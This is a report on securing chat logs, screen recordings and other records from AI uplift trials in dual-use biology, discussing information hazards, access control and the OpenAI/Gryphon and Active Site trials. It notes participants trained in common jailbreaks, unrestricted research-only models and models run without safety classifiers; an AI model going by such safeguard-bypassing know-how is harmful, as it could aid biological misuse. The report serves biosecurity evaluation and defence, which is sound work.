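# Protecting hazardous content in the records of AI uplift trials

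## What a trial records and why the records can be dangerous

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model improves people's performance by comparing people who have access to the model with people who do not. The comparison group typically has internet access alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers usually assign participants at random to groups (the trial's arms), set every arm the same tasks and compare the results. Many of these trials deal with dual-use biology, where the same skills serve medicine and weapons. Developers and governments want to know whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could enable an untrained person to do work that used to take years of training.

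The main result of a trial is the difference in final scores. Researchers also keep interaction records, which are any traces of what a participant did with the AI or the web, such as chat logs, search histories, screen recordings, keystrokes, and notes. When the task is sensitive, these records are too, so it may be dangerous to share them as evidence for the trial's findings.

Researchers keep these records mostly because scores explain so little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, run by the research organisation Active Site. Four of the 77 people with AI access completed the main sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 with only the internet. Those numbers show no benefit, but they are too small to support much of a conclusion. The transcripts showed that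 participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models often gave them wrong sequences and wrong reagents for assembling pieces of DNA. Anyone judging next year's model needs to know that, because a better model could remove the obstacle.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, with ten participants, far too few for a statistical test. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they take the stronger position that observations of how people use the AI should count as an outcome equal in importance to the scores. They also argue that researchers should note the number and type of mistakes at each stage. In early sessions they had watched a version of ChatGPT tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, an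 error that a pass/fail table would not record.

Records also help researchers enforce the trial's rules. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, logged every model call on their study platform, partly to catch participants in the internet-only arm who used AI anyway.

### One exchange and its copies

Suppose a trial tests whether AI helps people bake. A participant in the AI arm types that her sourdough starter has stopped rising. The model's first diagnosis is a cold kitchen. She replies that the kitchen is at 25 degrees, and the model's second diagnosis is that the starter is underfed and needs feeding twice a day. She pastes that answer into her notes. The exchange takes two minutes, and seven copies of it can remain afterward.

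| Copy | What it holds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Study platform log | Both questions and both answers, with times and her participant code | The research team |
| Model provider's log | The same text, as it passed through the company's servers | The AI company |
| Screen video | The chat, plus every other window she had open | The research team or a recording contractor |
| Keystroke file | Everything she typed, including a sentence she deleted before sending | The research team |
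| Participant's notes | The second answer, without the wrong one | The participant, at least until she hands them in |
| Analyst's export | The conversation in a spreadsheet, beside her arm and her score | Whoever has the analyst's computer |
| Backup | Any of the above, as it stood on the night of the copy | An IT department or a cloud company |

If the question were about a pathogen instead of sourdough, the record in each row would need separate protection. Redacting a passage in the platform log would not remove it from the video, and deleting the log would not delete its backup.

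The records of real trials are less tidy than the table. For each task, Zhang and colleagues had participants take notes in a new Google Doc and upload it as a PDF at the end, which created two copies. Participants submitted a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes, on tasks that could last up to 13 hours, and afterwards wrote at least a paragraph on how the work had gone. The platform recorded their queries automatically but did not capture Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes long reports, so participants had to export those reports and upload them by hand. The longest and most organised documents in the study therefore passed through the participants' own computers.

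The records can also be too long for anyone to check line by line for dangerous passages without a great deal of help. In the Active Site trial, people with AI access averaged 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to analyse. At 23 prompts a day, 77 people attending about 37 sessions each would produce some 65,000 prompts, each with an answer.

### Hazards from data, ideas and attention

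The standard name for this kind of danger is information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or help somebody do harm. Most of the later literature uses his definition. He sorted such hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and three of these forms bear directly on trial records.

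In a data hazard, the danger comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In a trial, the equivalent is an answer that gives exact quantities, sequences or conditions. Redaction (masking a passage before someone else reads it) works best for this kind of hazard because a person can identify the lines to mask.

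An idea hazard can be dangerous without such detail. A general approach may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough to start people working on it. Idea hazards are harder to redact, because the plan may still be completely clear from the order of the questions after every number has been removed from a conversation.

Information can create an attention hazard by directing would-be attackers to promising methods, even when every fact involved is already public. There are countless ways to do harm and most of them work badly, so anything that singles out the promising ones shortens an attacker's search. A trial's task list does this because experts chose the tasks as the steps that matter, and its marking scheme does it too. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which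 reports a 100-person trial, withholds both the full task list and the marking scheme for this reason.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so a model's wrong answer is not a hazard by itself. If the record also includes a failing grade for that answer, the two together are a small hazard, because a reader could learn from them which route to avoid.

### What a transcript adds to its sources

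Even if every fact in a chat log came from a public web page, the log can be more useful to an attacker than the pages were, because somebody has already found the facts, chosen among them and put them in order. The trials provide some evidence of this. OpenAI found that participants with access to GPT-4, its leading model at the time, tended to write longer answers with more of the relevant details, and suggested that people searching the web don't always write down what they find. The measured gain in completeness was 0.82 points out of 10 for experts and 0.41 for students, neither statistically significant. The effect on structure is clearer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI access raised the share of answers containing step-by-step lists by 22 percentage points.

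Transcripts also record follow-up questions. The first answer about the sourdough was wrong for that kitchen, and the participant's reply produced a better one. A later reader of the transcript gets the better answer without having to correct the first. OpenAI used human participants instead of a fixed list of questions because people tailor their prompts, correct the model's mistakes and follow up. In a laboratory trial, these exchanges can go on for weeks, with participants coming back to report what happened at the bench. The transcripts accumulate troubleshooting, which published methods tend to leave out.

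The trial may also use a model that the public cannot. In OpenAI's trial, the experts who had AI access worked with a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous biological questions directly. A simple text search found refusals in about 1% of their conversations, compared with about 10% of conversations with the standard model, which the students used. In the Active Site trial, the models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs and block hazardous ones. Logs from such models can contain answers that an outsider with an ordinary account could get only with effort, or not at all.

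It is unclear how much safeguards reduce the hazardous content in a trial's logs. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. If the safeguards did have little effect, logs from ordinary models may contain nearly as much hazardous content as logs from unrestricted ones. But the figure is based on what participants happened to write about their work, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards did nothing.

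A transcript can also be less reliable than its sources. The wrong DNA sequences that Hong and colleagues found would mislead a thief as they misled the participants, and OpenAI's research-only model sometimes cited sources that did not exist. Someone who steals raw chat logs cannot easily tell the good advice from the confident errors. The analyst's export removes that difficulty by putting a score next to each conversation. It is probably the most worrying of the seven copies, and it is also the most likely to be stored on a laptop.

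### The dispute over public material

The case for relaxing protections starts with OpenAI researchers' review of participants' search histories. They found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice, even for quite dangerous pathogens, were easier to find online than they had expected. Since bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, they thought the bottleneck was probably access to laboratories or expertise. The Los Alamos pilot started from a similar premise, that an untrained person usually lacks skill more than knowledge. In the Active Site trial, both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If public videos teach laboratory work better than chatbots do, restricting access to the chat logs provides little protection.

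*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) supports this. It proposes that information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available. By that standard, text copied from a textbook is not highly hazardous, because it adds nothing to that capacity.

But a trial's records can be dangerous even when their sources are public. Bostrom called it a mistake to suppose that discussing an idea is harmless because the idea is already public. OpenAI reported how much was online but still trained its participants to treat what they produced as potentially useful to an adversary, whatever its origin. The public pages are scattered across the web, while the records contain what a participant has made of them after several hours.

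Lewis and colleagues also give the best argument against relying too casually on their own test. How much protection a public fact needs depends on who might misuse it. Sharing easily found material adds little risk if the concern is a few sophisticated attackers, who will find it on their own. But many unsophisticated attackers may never find it, so publicising even an easy discovery carries a risk when they are the concern. Trials with novices exist because people worry about unsophisticated attackers. It would be strange to run such a trial on the assumption that novices struggle to find and use public information, and then defend releasing the logs on the assumption that they don't.

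The same paper compares a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous. The hardest piece may be tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by practice and seldom write down. A conversation in which someone describes a failed attempt and gets a correction that works is one of the few ways such knowledge gets written down.

The size of the danger also depends on the trial's result. If the AI arm did no better than the internet arm, its chat logs gave participants, on average, little that a search engine would not have given them. If it did much better, the logs contain whatever made the difference. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. So the records that outsiders have most reason to check are also the ones with the best reason to stay locked. (A null result is only partly reassuring,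 since it describes the average conversation, and a thief is under no obligation to read the average ones.)

Secrecy can still do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe how scientists in 2013 reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. That limited the number of groups who could work on a treatment. It also helped to hide a mistake. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium and tested it, their results contradicted the original claims, including the claim about antitoxins.

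Researchers running recent trials have mostly chosen to publish their findings but withhold the detail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their main finding, that novices with AI can match experts on some of these tasks, is itself an attention hazard. They published it anyway, without operational information, arguing that concealment would delay the development of safeguards. Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks before it authorised publication. Researchers may also have legal reasons for caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that running or publishing a study on AI assistance in weapons development could inadvertently breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

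That compromise seems reasonable for papers. It leaves the question of who may see the records underneath them.

### Who could misuse the records, and basic access control

The obvious threat is outside thieves, who would want the export with scores attached. A more ordinary threat is a curious research assistant or system administrator who opens a file and, meaning no harm, tells a friend what was in it.

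Researchers cannot keep the material from participants, who have already seen it and wrote part of it. They can only limit the number of participants and what those people take away, for instance by forbidding them to save anything. One of OpenAI's reasons for stopping at 100 people was that every repeat of the trial exposes a new group to the material.

Later recipients include reviewers, other laboratories and whoever inherits the archive. They matter because information can become more dangerous after it is shared. Lewis and colleagues point out that this can happen when a technique the information depends on becomes cheap. A file that was safe enough to share in one year may not be safe enough five years later, when the recipient already has it.

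The basic defence against all of these people is least-privilege access, which gives each person or program only the access the job requires, and only for as long as the job lasts. In the baking trial, a coder (a person or program that sorts records into categories) who is counting how often participants corrected the model needs the chat text, but not the screen video or the scores. The administrator who runs the backups needs to move files but not read them, and encryption can enforce that limit. Trials already restrict access for scientific reasons. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the researchers who collected data had no access to the answers to the unpublished questions, so that they could not influence the results.

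The companion measure is an audit log, which records who opened, copied or changed which file and when. It should be stored where the people it covers cannot edit it. The log does not block access, and it will not record someone photographing a screen. It is useful for deterring curious people and for helping investigators work out which copies to ask about after a leak. A research team can set up both measures for its own copies, but it has to rely on the model provider for the provider's log.

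## The OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific trial of 2024

OpenAI's 100-person trial best shows how these protections work in practice, because no other developer seems to have published as full an account of how it secured an uplift trial. OpenAI ran the trial with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, and released the results in January 2024.

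The trial's findings about AI are now dated. It tested GPT-4, and OpenAI has since classed a later product, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in biology. According to *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, this means OpenAI sees a risk that the product could meaningfully help novices create harmful biological agents. OpenAI and Gryphon also built a set of long written questions about biological threats, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rejects these as a main indicator because models now score too near the top for the questions to distinguish between them. The trial's security measures are less dated because most of them would work the same way with any model.

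### Design and results

Fifty participants had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. The experts used the research-only version of GPT-4 and the students used the standard one.

The researchers divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and each participant worked alone on one written task per stage. A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology marked the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which arm they came from. A second expert confirmed the marks, and an OpenAI model checked them again. The 100 participants produced about 500 hazardous answers.

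On a 10-point scale, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for experts without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

That verdict depends on OpenAI's decision to correct for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared the arms on five measures, for five tasks and in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. With that many, a few large differences will probably appear by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have been statistically significant.

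Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks OpenAI should have led with that single test. He argues that the correction guards against running many tests in search of a significant result, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate. He also notes that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 times if each task were a coin flip. But the tasks weren't fully independent, because the same 50 people did all of them, and an arm that happened to get the stronger biologists would tend to win every time. His evidence from the formulation task is weaker still. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, against one of the 25 without it. Only five people reached that score, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about one time in six.

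Marcus is right about the main question, though. OpenAI intended the trial as a tripwire and acknowledged that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for uplift trials, recommends lenient statistical corrections. It also recommends publishing the uncorrected results. The fairest reading is that the trial gave some evidence of modest help for experts and very little evidence either way about students.

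### People, machines and rooms

OpenAI limited participation to US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check. Participants signed nondisclosure agreements and gave informed consent through Gryphon's ethics review process. OpenAI does not explain the citizenship and residency requirement, but a likely reason is US export-control law, under which giving certain technical information to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even inside the country. The background check is a modest filter because it misses people who plan to cause harm but have no convictions.

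Gryphon then trained the participants in three subjects. The dual-use research session covered the seven kinds of experimental effect that US policy singled out for oversight. In the confidentiality session, Gryphon told participants not to discuss the tasks, post anything online or save anything they produced. In the last session, it taught them to get good answers from a language model, including by using common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI lists this training for all participants, so even the internet-only arms seem to have learned the jailbreaks. Teaching them to the students with GPT-4 made sense because OpenAI wanted to measure everything the model could do, but participants also left with a skill they could try on any chatbot.

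The models ran on OpenAI's servers, which participants reached through an end-to-end encrypted connection. The servers sat behind a firewall in a restricted part of the company's systems. The endpoint (the address through which participants reached the model) was open only during the experiment. Limiting access to the time it was needed follows the principle of least privilege, and it meant that nobody could use a leaked password afterward to query the research-only model.

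Encryption protected the conversations on their way to the servers, but not the copies that OpenAI kept. The company saved participants' queries to the model and tracked their web searches for later analysis. Its account is the best public description of security in an uplift trial, but it does not cover where the company stored these records, who could open them or when it would delete them. The web searches also went to outside companies, which presumably kept their own logs.

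The experts worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a supervisor watched their screens. These measures guarded against participants photographing the screens. They applied to all 50 experts, including the 25 who had no AI. This also made the comparison sounder, because supervising only the AI group might have affected its scores.

The students were supervised live and told not to use phones, but OpenAI does not mention a secure site or confiscating their phones. This makes sense for the model, because the public could already use the standard version of GPT-4, but less sense for the tasks, which were the same for both groups.

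### Five tasks that do not combine

Gryphon also designed the tasks to limit what participants could learn. It based each of the five on a different biological agent and a different process, so that someone who completed them all would not learn every step needed to make any one weapon.

Unlike most of the other controls, this one keeps working after the session ends. The phone ban applies only during the session, and a nondisclosure agreement depends on the participant keeping her word. Even a participant who breaks every rule, or a thief who steals the whole archive, can pass on only unconnected pieces.

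The drawback is that the trial could not measure how well AI helps people combine separate steps into one plan. Someone following a single plan has to notice when an early choice rules out a later method, and a chatbot might be very good at spotting that. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting this kind of evaluation, draws on interviews with people who had run uplift studies, several of whom described a trade-off between following a whole pathway and studying particular steps in depth. Many also found tasks that only involve planning on paper "highly dubious" as a stand-in for a real threat.

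Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, made the opposite trade-off. They had 15 teams of three each devise a complete plan for an attack, as Matthew Walsh (2024) describes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. This is closer to what an attacker would do, but it leaves the researchers with complete attack plans to protect, even if, as in RAND's case, graders judge none of them likely to succeed.

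### What OpenAI withheld and what it published

OpenAI withheld the task list, the marking scheme and nearly all of the transcripts. It published one sample task, with a few examples of how graders marked it, and an image of one answer from the research-only model with grey bars over some of the text. It also published charts of average scores and of how many web pages and messages people used. It summarized the conversations with counts of refusals and a short review of 10 responses from the AI arm of each group.

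Those 20 responses are a small part of the about 250 that the two AI arms produced. The review is harmless and mildly informative. It reports that experts asked more detailed questions than students, and that the research-only model wrote longer lists, in one example 18 items compared with 10.

The refusal counts are one example of a result that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's text search found refusals in 30 student conversations and three expert ones. OpenAI also had GPT-4 classify the responses, and the gap was much smaller, with refusals or errors in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. Perhaps GPT-4 picked up more of the connection failures, which OpenAI says are mixed in with the refusals, or perhaps the search missed refusals with unusual wording. Someone with the conversations could probably settle this in an afternoon. The answer matters because the research-only model was not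 supposed to refuse, and if it sometimes did, the trial understated what an unrestricted model can do.

OpenAI also promised readers "raw data" in its appendix. The appendix ends with the heading "Data downloads", but the text does not describe any files there. "Raw data" could have meant each participant's scores or only the numbers behind the charts. Publishing individual scores would let anyone redo the statistics without revealing any biology. Marcus, whose main complaint was about the statistics, argued from the printed charts, a table and the footnote, and relied on a colleague's guess about how a fuller analysis would come out. This is weak evidence that he did not have the individual scores.

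Other questions can be studied only with the participants' answers. Under the marking scheme, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps in that category. Walsh objects that somebody who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. He suggests studying which steps people missed and why, which requires both the answers and the scheme. Walsh also writes that the trial used just one threat scenario, but OpenAI says that every task involved a different agent and process. Because the other tasks were secret, he may have generalised from the one sample that OpenAI printed.

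Gryphon also had material to protect, because it wrote the tasks and the marking scheme and graded the answers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte acquired Gryphon in April 2024, three months after OpenAI published. Any material Gryphon had kept presumably came under the control of Deloitte, which had not owned the firm when participants signed their agreements. The paper also lists Gryphon as the outside partner in three of the four early studies it compares, including RAND's and one by Anthropic, another AI company. Using one specialist firm limits how many people see hazardous tasks, but one breach could then expose material from several trials.

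### What the small sample cost

A larger trial would have made some of this secrecy easier to accept, because a clear difference in scores is convincing even to people who cannot read the transcripts. OpenAI kept the trial to 100 participants partly to save money and time and partly to limit how many people were exposed to hazardous content. It also expected other developers to run their own trials, which would expose more people.

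The cost of a small sample is a loss of statistical power, which is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists. Suppose researchers want 80% power from a one-sided test at the 5% level. Such a test looks only for improvement, and when there is none it gives a false alarm one time in 20. With *n* people in each arm, the smallest difference the researchers can count on detecting is about

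(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The 1.645 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% power.

With 25 people per arm, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 0.70 standard deviations. That is a large effect, since the average person with AI would have to outscore about three-quarters of the people without it. With 100 per arm, the figure falls to 0.35, because halving the detectable difference takes four times as many people.

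| People per arm | People in a four-arm trial | Detectable difference at 80% power | Detectable difference at 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The last column uses the minimum statistical power that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends. At that power, OpenAI's trial could reliably detect only differences of almost a full standard deviation or more.

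The Bonferroni correction made the trial even less sensitive. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 comparisons, each one was tested at the 0.1% level, and the smallest difference the trial could detect with 80% power rose from 0.70 to about 1.1 standard deviations.

The footnote about total accuracy gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If it refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, that gain must have been at least 0.47 standard deviations, because a smaller one would not be statistically significant with 25 people per arm, even in an uncorrected test. A trial of that size would detect a true effect of 0.47 standard deviations only about half the time, compared with about 95% of the time for a trial with 100 people per arm.

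Moving to 100 participants per arm would have exposed 300 more people to potentially hazardous information. If, for illustration, each vetted participant has a one in 10,000 chance of ever misusing what she learned, the larger sample raises the chance of at least one misuse from about 1% to about 4%. That is a serious increase if the information could enable an attack, but Gryphon had designed the tasks so that it couldn't do so on its own. The smaller trial was a poor tradeoff too, because it exposed 100 people and still did not get a clear answer.

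OpenAI could also have increased the trial's statistical power without exposing more people, by recruiting 100 experts and splitting them into two arms of 50. This would have lowered the detectable difference to 0.50. The trial would then have had no students, but OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about the students anyway, because they were older (median age 25) and more experienced than it had intended.

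The secure site and the grading were probably bigger obstacles to expanding the trial than participants' pay. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour, so another 150 experts for five hours each would have cost about $75,000. With 400 participants, specialists would have had 2,000 answers to mark.

Small trials have continued, sometimes with conclusions that their samples are too small to support. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much the models Beam and Kimi K3 helped novices plan a biological attack. It acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that one outlier affected it, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Failing to find a difference in a small sample does not show that there is none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test in this situation, which checks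 whether the data rule out an effect of the size people are worried about.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a larger trial, with 527 red teams, which act as attackers, across three arms. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anyone running a trial that large has to accept far more exposure than OpenAI did.

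Romero-Severson and colleagues prioritize the mechanisms of uplift over statistical significance. This is sensible for a small trial, but the evidence of those mechanisms is in the transcripts. Researchers who keep a trial small for security depend more on its records, yet the same security concerns prevent them from showing those records to anyone.

### Time limits, missing tools and two versions of GPT-4

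For security reasons, OpenAI also limited the supervised sessions to five hours. The median participant took about three hours, and only two of the 100 failed to finish. But attackers can spend months checking a plan for weak points and returning to the model with new questions, and the trial could not measure how much AI would help with that.

OpenAI also turned off the model's tools, including web browsing and data analysis. Participants could still search the web themselves, so the loss of browsing may not have mattered much. But OpenAI acknowledged that tools could make the model noticeably more useful for these tasks.

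Giving only the experts the research-only model caused a different problem. The students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the standard model's safeguards, which probably lowered their scores. The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 also cannot show that AI helps experts more than students, because the two groups used different models. OpenAI's next trial avoided this. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), both experts and novices took part in three arms, with the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o. But OpenAI reported that whole trial in a paragraph and a chart.

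An outside team could repeat the 2024 trial with more people and more time, but it would need OpenAI's help to use the same model, because the experts' 0.88 result came from an unreleased or modified one. Walsh points out that funding a university or nonprofit to run such studies does not give it access to these models.

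## The Active Site laboratory trial: harmless tasks and models without safety classifiers

OpenAI and Gryphon set hazardous questions and guarded the answers. Active Site, the nonprofit behind the 2025 laboratory trial, needed much less protection because its tasks were harmless in themselves. It could therefore recruit novices through university advertisements and social media. Hong and colleagues report that participants had to be available adults with adequate English and almost no laboratory experience. They mention no citizenship rule, background check or nondisclosure agreement.

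The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants worked on five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three form the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Few people in either arm completed all three (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without).

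The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI access multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made things worse. The result still led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to an essay that one of the trial's co-authors wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

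### How the tasks lowered the hazard

Active Site used proxy tasks, which require the same skills as dangerous tasks but use harmless materials. Laboratories sort biological agents into four risk groups, with group 1 the safest. The bacteria and the virus in the trial belonged to group 1, and the RNA was harmless and unrelated to either. The human cells belonged to group 2 but had tested negative for human pathogens. In its summary of the trial, Active Site adds that the virus cannot replicate by itself and is simpler to build than influenza.

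The tasks were also mostly separate biologically. For the virus task, participants received ready-made DNA instead of using what they had assembled earlier, so no one's work ran continuously from sequence to virus. Active Site separated the physical materials, whereas OpenAI had separated its tasks to stop participants from learning a complete route to a weapon. But participants had to keep cells alive in one task before they could attempt the virus.

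Beginners make mistakes, so harmless starting materials are not enough to make their task safe. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, put safety first among five criteria for choosing a task. They consider a task safe only if no likely mistake could create a hazard either. The task in their pilot was to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin.

Because the tasks were harmless, Active Site could also publish its tests. Hong and colleagues print the goal of every task, the steps that lead up to it and the pass mark, details that OpenAI mostly withheld. Most outcomes depended on laboratory measurements, such as machine counts of living cells and DNA sequencing by a company. Another laboratory can therefore judge whether the tests were fair without reading any chats.

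### Why the chat logs may still need protection

The trial used harmless materials, but the advice in its logs could also help someone working with dangerous ones. Active Site gave participants only broad goals and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. Participants had to get their methods from the web or from a model, and ask again when something failed. Much of that troubleshooting would apply equally to dangerous work, because a proxy task is informative only if its skills carry over to the real one. A more realistic proxy would therefore produce logs that are more useful to someone attempting the real task.

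This is probably a modest concern for most of the material. Universities teach these standard techniques to undergraduates, and the trial found no clear benefit from AI on the full sequence. By the test Lewis and colleagues propose, most of the logs would add little to what is already widely available.

The risk from off-topic questions is harder to dismiss. Participants could freely use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the models ran without safety classifiers. The 77 people in the AI arm each attended about 37 four-hour sessions, which gave them around 11,400 hours of access in total. Someone learning to make a harmless virus might well ask how the procedure would differ for a harmful one. Hong and colleagues report no rule against such questions and do not say whether anyone asked one.

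A model without a classifier can still refuse, because developers also train models to decline dangerous requests. Answers to any such requests could therefore range from a refusal to a full explanation. Hong and colleagues do not report how often models refused.

Hong and colleagues also do not explain why the classifiers were off. A likely reason is that a classifier designed to stop biological misuse would sometimes block harmless questions about growing viruses, so the trial would have measured the effect of the classifier along with that of the model. But a classifier can also flag messages without blocking them. The researchers do not mention using one this way, which would have left participants' access unchanged and produced a rough list of the passages most in need of protection.

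### Where the records went

Active Site relied on outside software and services for most of its record-keeping.

| Tool or company | What it handled |
|---|---|
| REDCap, a database program for research | Attendance, surveys, task results and the hidden list of who was in which arm |
| Google Drive | Participants' laboratory notebooks and files from laboratory tests |
| Veriato, software for monitoring computer users | Use of applications, windows and documents, and screen time |
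| Webtime Tracker, a browser extension | Time spent on websites |
| Plasmidsaurus, a sequencing company | DNA samples and their sequences |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Prompts, uploaded images and answers |

The notebooks on Google Drive could be as sensitive as the chats if participants copied answers into them. The AI companies also had their own copies of the conversations, under their own retention rules. The Los Alamos pilot similarly depended on OpenAI, which supplied its models, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025).

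Hong and colleagues recorded the chat logs throughout the trial and counted the prompts with a script, but they do not say where Active Site stored the logs. Their count of uploaded images excludes Anthropic's Claude because it offered no way to export files. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, so the share of participants who uploaded images may be higher than the reported 60%.

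Software like Veriato can usually record screens and keystrokes as well. Hong and colleagues list only measures of usage, so it is unclear whether they switched those functions on. If they did, the monitoring files would be more complete than the chat logs.

Each participant had a random four-letter code for submitting samples and an invented name, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily use. The codes and names protect privacy and help to hide who was in which arm, but they don't make hazardous content in the records any less useful to a thief.

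The blinding probably gave the logs some temporary protection. An independent statistician loaded the arm assignments into REDCap, which hid them from the staff. Only the two coordinators who collected the samples knew the assignments. Reading a chat log would reveal the participant's arm, so the other researchers could not read the logs without breaking the blinding. That restriction ended when they unblinded the data, and Hong and colleagues do not describe what replaced it. They also do not explain who managed the chatbot accounts and the monitoring software while the trial was blinded.

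Every outside company adds employees, passwords and backups that the research team does not control. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a web analytics company it used, and exported the names and email addresses of some users of its developer platform. OpenAI said the attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems or take any chats. A break-in at a company that monitors a trial could be worse, because that company might also hold a record of what participants wrote.

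Researchers could encrypt the chat logs before uploading them and keep the key elsewhere, so that a thief who broke into the host would get only unreadable files. This would be easier than keeping everything in-house, which is not obviously safer, since a small nonprofit is unlikely to guard a server better than Google does. Researchers can also drop tools they do not need. The browser tracker, for instance, seems to overlap with Veriato.

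### Reading 65,000 prompts

Before Active Site could safely release the logs, someone would have to find the hazardous passages. Reading the AI arm's roughly 65,000 prompts and their answers, at one minute per exchange, would take about 1,100 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work. Having a second reader check for missed passages would double the hours.

A minute may be too little, since the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. That is roughly a million words, which would take about 70 hours to read at an ordinary pace. Some of those tokens may be earlier messages that the model reprocessed with each new prompt, which would leave less to read. At the other extreme, two people left within 48 hours without using the models.

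At $60 an hour, 1,100 hours of reading would cost only $66,000, or about 3.5% of the $1.9 million METR says the trial cost. The co-author who wrote the essay considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and the essay lists searching "hundreds of pages" for wrong advice among the problems future teams will have to solve. People who can search for hazards are probably rarer still, because they must know enough virology to recognise a dangerous answer and the research team must trust them with it.

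Reading a random sample takes much less time and would be enough to describe how novices use AI, but not to clear the logs for release. If readers check *n* prompts and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Checking 3,000 prompts takes 50 hours and puts that limit at one in 1,000, so the whole set could still contain 65 hazardous exchanges. If the logs contained only one, readers would have to read 95% of the prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

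### Who approved publication, and what is public

An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the trial's protocol. Such bodies mainly protect participants and people in and around the laboratory, and do not usually judge whether a published result could help an attacker. Active Site gave that job to an advisory board of ten experts, who also advised on the trial's design and authorised publication.

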